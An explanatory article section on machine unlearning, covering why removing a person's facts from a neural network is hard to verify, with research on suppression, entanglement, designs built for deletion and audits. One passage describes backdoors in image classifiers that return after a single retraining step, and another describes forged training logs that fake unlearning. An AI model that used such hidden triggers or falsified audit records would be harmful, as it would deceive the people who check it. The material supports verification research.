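The other way out is to know the code. A developer who knows that the top row holds v₁ can set that row to zero, which removes Marrow from every answer and leaves Lunde's signal at 1. But the weights don't reveal the code. If p is the sum of Marrow's two keys, then

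v₁pᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = (v₁ + v₂)pᵀ + v₂(k₂ − p)ᵀ

Both sides give the same six weights but divide them into two different pairs of answers and keys. Someone with only the weights couldn't tell which pair stood for Marrow and Lunde.

### What changes in a nonlinear network

In a linear memory, if two questions each return nothing, any combination of them also returns nothing. A threshold removes this guarantee. Suppose the memory has its original weights but outputs v₁ only to the extent that it exceeds 1.5. Marrow's name and her description each produce 1.3, so neither returns anything about her. A question that includes both produces 2.6, and the memory outputs 1.1. Lunde's own signal is still 1, and the developer has not changed any of the six weights.

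Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this kind of suppression in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. Removing that axis made B undetectable but more than doubled the average error on A. They then trained other copies to stop reconstructing B while keeping the compression step fixed. This also removed B from the output, but the error on A did not change.

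In the suppressed networks, an input containing B got a higher B output than one without it only 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Restoring a single number, the bias that sets the threshold for B, raised this to 81.5%. The recovery was incomplete, since at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a cruder repair that read out the size of the hidden signal but not its sign. The B output rose sharply, but mostly for inputs that contained A rather than B. A tester who checked only for a stronger output would have mistaken this for recovery.

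When suppression could also change the compression step, restoring the bias recovered almost nothing, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511, where 0.5 is chance. More flexible predictors still detected traces of B. So when the output shows no sign of B, the signal may be intact but blocked by a threshold, badly weakened, or anywhere in between.

### Practical and principled barriers

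Four conditions make removal hard to verify. Most of them combine practical barriers, which more money, more data or better methods could remove, with principled barriers that would remain.

A tester can't ask a model every possible question, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²³ prompts of only five tokens. For a claim of suppression, this is a practical problem, which the tester can reduce by limiting the claim to a defined set of questions. If none of 300 questions drawn at random from that set elicits the information, the 95% upper limit on the share that would is about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to questions that a determined user chooses to get around the removal. For a claim of erasure, testing answers is insufficient even in principle, because a complete list of the model's answers would not reveal everything its weights contain.

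Testing cannot, even in principle, verify that a model has lost facts that Marrow shares with other people or that follow from facts about them. For example, as long as the model must keep the facts about her mother, no test can show that it is unable to work out that Per is her brother. A tester can check a narrower claim, such as "The model doesn't name Hale's wife."

The lack of a reference model is mainly a practical barrier, due to cost and access to the training data. Even with a reference, retraining with another seed would give a somewhat different model, so the fairest standard is a range of references. Yu and colleagues also showed that methods using only the forget set cannot, in general, reach retrain equivalence.

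Unknown storage is only a practical barrier for models not yet trained, because the developer can decide where the facts will go, as LACUNA did. In existing models, testers have to rely on attribution methods that they can't check independently, though better methods may change this. But if the same weights store facts about Marrow and many other people, there is no separate place to edit, even with a perfect map of the storage.

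### What entanglement costs

Researchers call a model's knowledge of two subjects entangled when it shares representations or weights. In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues tested whether entanglement causes collateral damage. They varied the model and kept the data and the unlearning methods the same.

They varied the separation using selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The method reserves a small part of the model's weights for one subject, here biology, and biology articles can change only those weights. For a sample of other articles, it switches the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. The rest of the data trains the whole model as usual.

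Wybitul and colleagues trained six 254-million-weight models on English Wikipedia and used the method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. Biology and other knowledge separated most sharply between the 40% and 60% models. The researchers then compared all six after unlearning had raised each model's prediction error on biology by the same amount.

With two of the three unlearning methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the most separated ones. With the third, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. None of the methods tried to protect knowledge of medicine, chemistry or environmental science, which are close to biology. Separation reduced the damage to these fields by a similar factor with one method, but made no clear difference with another.

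Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training method may have changed other things besides entanglement. Biology is also a much larger target than one person. Still, the six-weight memory gives a reason to expect the same for people, because halving the overlap between two names would cut the neighbor's loss to a quarter. The damage to what a model knows about Marrow's family and colleagues may then depend as much on how the model was organized before her request as on the developer's removal method.

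### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, proved that no score based on a model's outputs can show that information has gone from inside it. Their proof combines the original model with an unlearned model that passes every test. The combined model runs both side by side up to the last hidden layer, and connects the original's half to the output with weights of zero. It gives the same outputs as the unlearned model for every input, so its accuracy, answer probabilities and resistance to any query-based attack must also be the same. Yet it still computes everything that the original model's last hidden layer did, and a probe can read the information there.

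Yong and colleagues had already proved that two models can produce all the same outputs and still differ internally. The newer argument extends this to any score computed from the outputs.

The proof assumes that the type of model has room for the extra half. If a tester knows that the model is only a linear output layer on known features, enough independent inputs determine all its weights, as three questions did for the six-weight memory. The proof also shows only that such a model can exist, and a developer who unlearns in good faith has no reason to build one.

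However, ordinary edits can have a similar result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small image classifiers forget the handwritten digit 3. One method only deleted the output for that digit, leaving every hidden layer unchanged. Almost all the methods, including that one, reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. None of the approximate methods matched the range of five retrained models on every probe.

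They also tested backdoors, hidden marks that make a classifier give the answer an attacker has chosen. Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, lowered the success rate of three such attacks to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After the last layer was edited, one more training step with a few marked images included brought the rates back to between 76% and 100%. A model that had never learned the backdoors stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, so the edited models had not simply learned them from scratch.

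Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested no language models, and a language model has no output reserved for one person's facts that a developer could delete, since "Bergen" is also the right answer to questions about other people. The logic of the proof still applies to any model with room for a disconnected part. How much this matters to Marrow depends on who can access the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot will never reach the disconnected part, but someone who downloads the model could reconnect it. Probes can detect information left in that part, but detecting none doesn't prove that the information is gone.

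### Building models for removal

The trouble with the six-weight memory began when we added three items into one table. If we had kept a list of the items, we could have subtracted Marrow's two exactly and left Lunde's unchanged. Several groups have built models that keep something like this list.

Shilov and colleagues used selective gradient masking to remove a model's knowledge of biology. After training the model on Wikipedia, they zeroed the weights reserved for biology (one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer). The model then needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to return to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350, while one that had unlearned biology by RMU needed only 50. Because the zeroed model needed as many steps as the reference model trained on filtered data, the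 result supports a claim of erasure for a broad subject in a small model.

The method also works when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, 144 million tokens of Spanish text were not labeled for removal. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The method needs 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

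For a single person, the main difficulty is that the developer has to reserve the weights before training, when nobody knows who will ask for removal. Biology also made up 3.7% of the training text, far more than text about any one hydrologist would. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, work at a finer scale, assigning each training text its own "sink" neurons to collect what the model memorizes from it. They also derive an upper limit on how much memorization builds up in the neurons that all texts share. Their method suits passages that a model might repeat word for word, but a fact about Marrow that appears in many differently worded documents may still end up in the shared neurons.

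*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, an image classifier that stores a separate memory entry for each training image. Each entry pairs a key, which a fixed encoder computes from the image, with a vector learned in training. To classify a new image, the model looks up the entries with the most similar keys. To forget an image, the developer deletes its entry, which takes almost no time. The fastest of the other forgetting methods took 106 seconds on one standard set of images. Training MUNKEY took only 2% to 5% longer per pass through the data.

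After a random 10% of that set was removed, MUNKEY differed from a retrained version of itself by an average of 0.56 percentage points on four measures of accuracy and privacy. The best competing method differed from its own reference by 2.71 points. But the rest of the network also trained on the deleted images, and Laguna and colleagues say their design encourages separation without formally guaranteeing it. They tested the network without its memory and found that an attack could barely identify the network's training images. That attack relies on the network's outputs, so the result supports a claim that the model behaves like a reference, but not a claim of erasure.

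A proof of erasure is possible if training is simple enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built "written" networks, which turn each image into features by rules fixed in advance and then compute the output weights by formula:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

G and B are sums with one term for each training example, and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its terms and solves the formula again. The full system also chooses λ and labels some images automatically. A deletion could change those choices, so the method rechecks every one that was close enough to flip. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result always matched full retraining, apart from rounding.

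This makes the networks less accurate. With hand-designed features, they classified only 49% of pictures correctly on a test with ten classes. With features from a large pretrained network they reached 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover what that network had already learned. In a chatbot, the pretrained part would be the language model itself, which contains the facts about Marrow. Exact deletion can also reveal what was deleted. By comparing the model before and after a deletion, an attacker could rank a deleted record as more likely to have been deleted than an undeleted one 89% to 98% of the time. Someone with both versions might therefore learn that Marrow had asked to be removed.

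### Keeping the facts outside the model

For language models, the closest thing to a list of items is an external store. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used an existing language model to mark facts in Wikipedia text, then copied them into a database of 54.6 million entries, such as Napoleon's date of birth. Their own model's training text included these facts, but training did not reward predicting them, so the model was under little pressure to memorize them and learned to look them up instead. A developer can remove a person by deleting that person's entries. On TOFU, deleting the entries made the model statistically indistinguishable from the reference on the forgotten authors, with no loss of general performance.

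In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked 12,228 such deletions in a model of this type with 382 million weights. They asked the model about each deleted fact with the database on and with it off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. With it on, the model still answered 0.7% of the questions correctly using the original database, and up to 13.6% using small databases designed to make deletion difficult.

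Nearly all of these answers came from related entries. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the database still had one giving Washington, D.C., as the seat of the US government. Deleting every entry under Marrow's name could likewise leave one that gives the birthplace of Northlight's founder. This problem is much easier to deal with than information left in the weights, because the developer can search the database and read its entries.

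The weights still have to be tested separately. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a more flexible model of this type with 360 million weights, then prevented it from looking anything up. The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Without the store |
|---|---|---|---|
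| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (questions about entities) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Without its store, the model scored clearly below the ordinary model only on T-REx. It did nearly as well on the two sets of questions and better on biographies. Some of these answers are probably guesses, but the scores still don't show that the weights hold much less than usual. Feldman and colleagues infer that the facts had moved out of the weights because scores dropped when the store was removed, but the comparison with the ordinary model is more informative.

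They also make the 0.11% look less conclusive. Raeesi and Roed tested a different model on different questions, but the way they switched off the database may matter too. Their model could still request a fact and received the reply "unknown", while Feldman and colleagues forced theirs to answer in plain text. A model that has just received "unknown" may not try to guess. Neither group reports training its model further to see whether deleted facts would come back.

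An external store therefore supports a strong claim that a fact is absent from the store, which anyone with access can check, and a weaker claim that it is absent from the weights. Developers also have to mark the facts throughout the training text before training starts, and any fact they miss goes into the weights as usual. Feldman and colleagues' store had about 240 million entries for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion once they added web text. The models are tiny by current standards, and it is still unclear how to keep such a store working after further training changes the model.

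### Showing that the procedure was followed

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that how a model is computed can prove forgetting, but its outputs can't. Knowing how the model was computed may be enough for a developer checking its own work, but an outsider also needs evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the final weights can't supply this evidence, because training with or without someone's data can produce the same weights. A training log may not supply it either. Each training step uses a small batch of data to change the weights. If a batch without Marrow's data would have made almost the same change, a dishonest developer can log that batch in place of the real one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, reports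 that such forgeries can reproduce the weights to within about one part in a million, close enough to pass the check.

Later work disputes how easy such forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites one analysis that found exact forgery unrealistic after accounting for how computers round numbers, and another that found forgery difficult and detectable. The two sides disagree about how often a false record could pass, but both accept that the weights alone don't reveal which data produced them. An outsider who wants proof of erasure therefore has to be able to audit the training and the deletion as well as the finished model.
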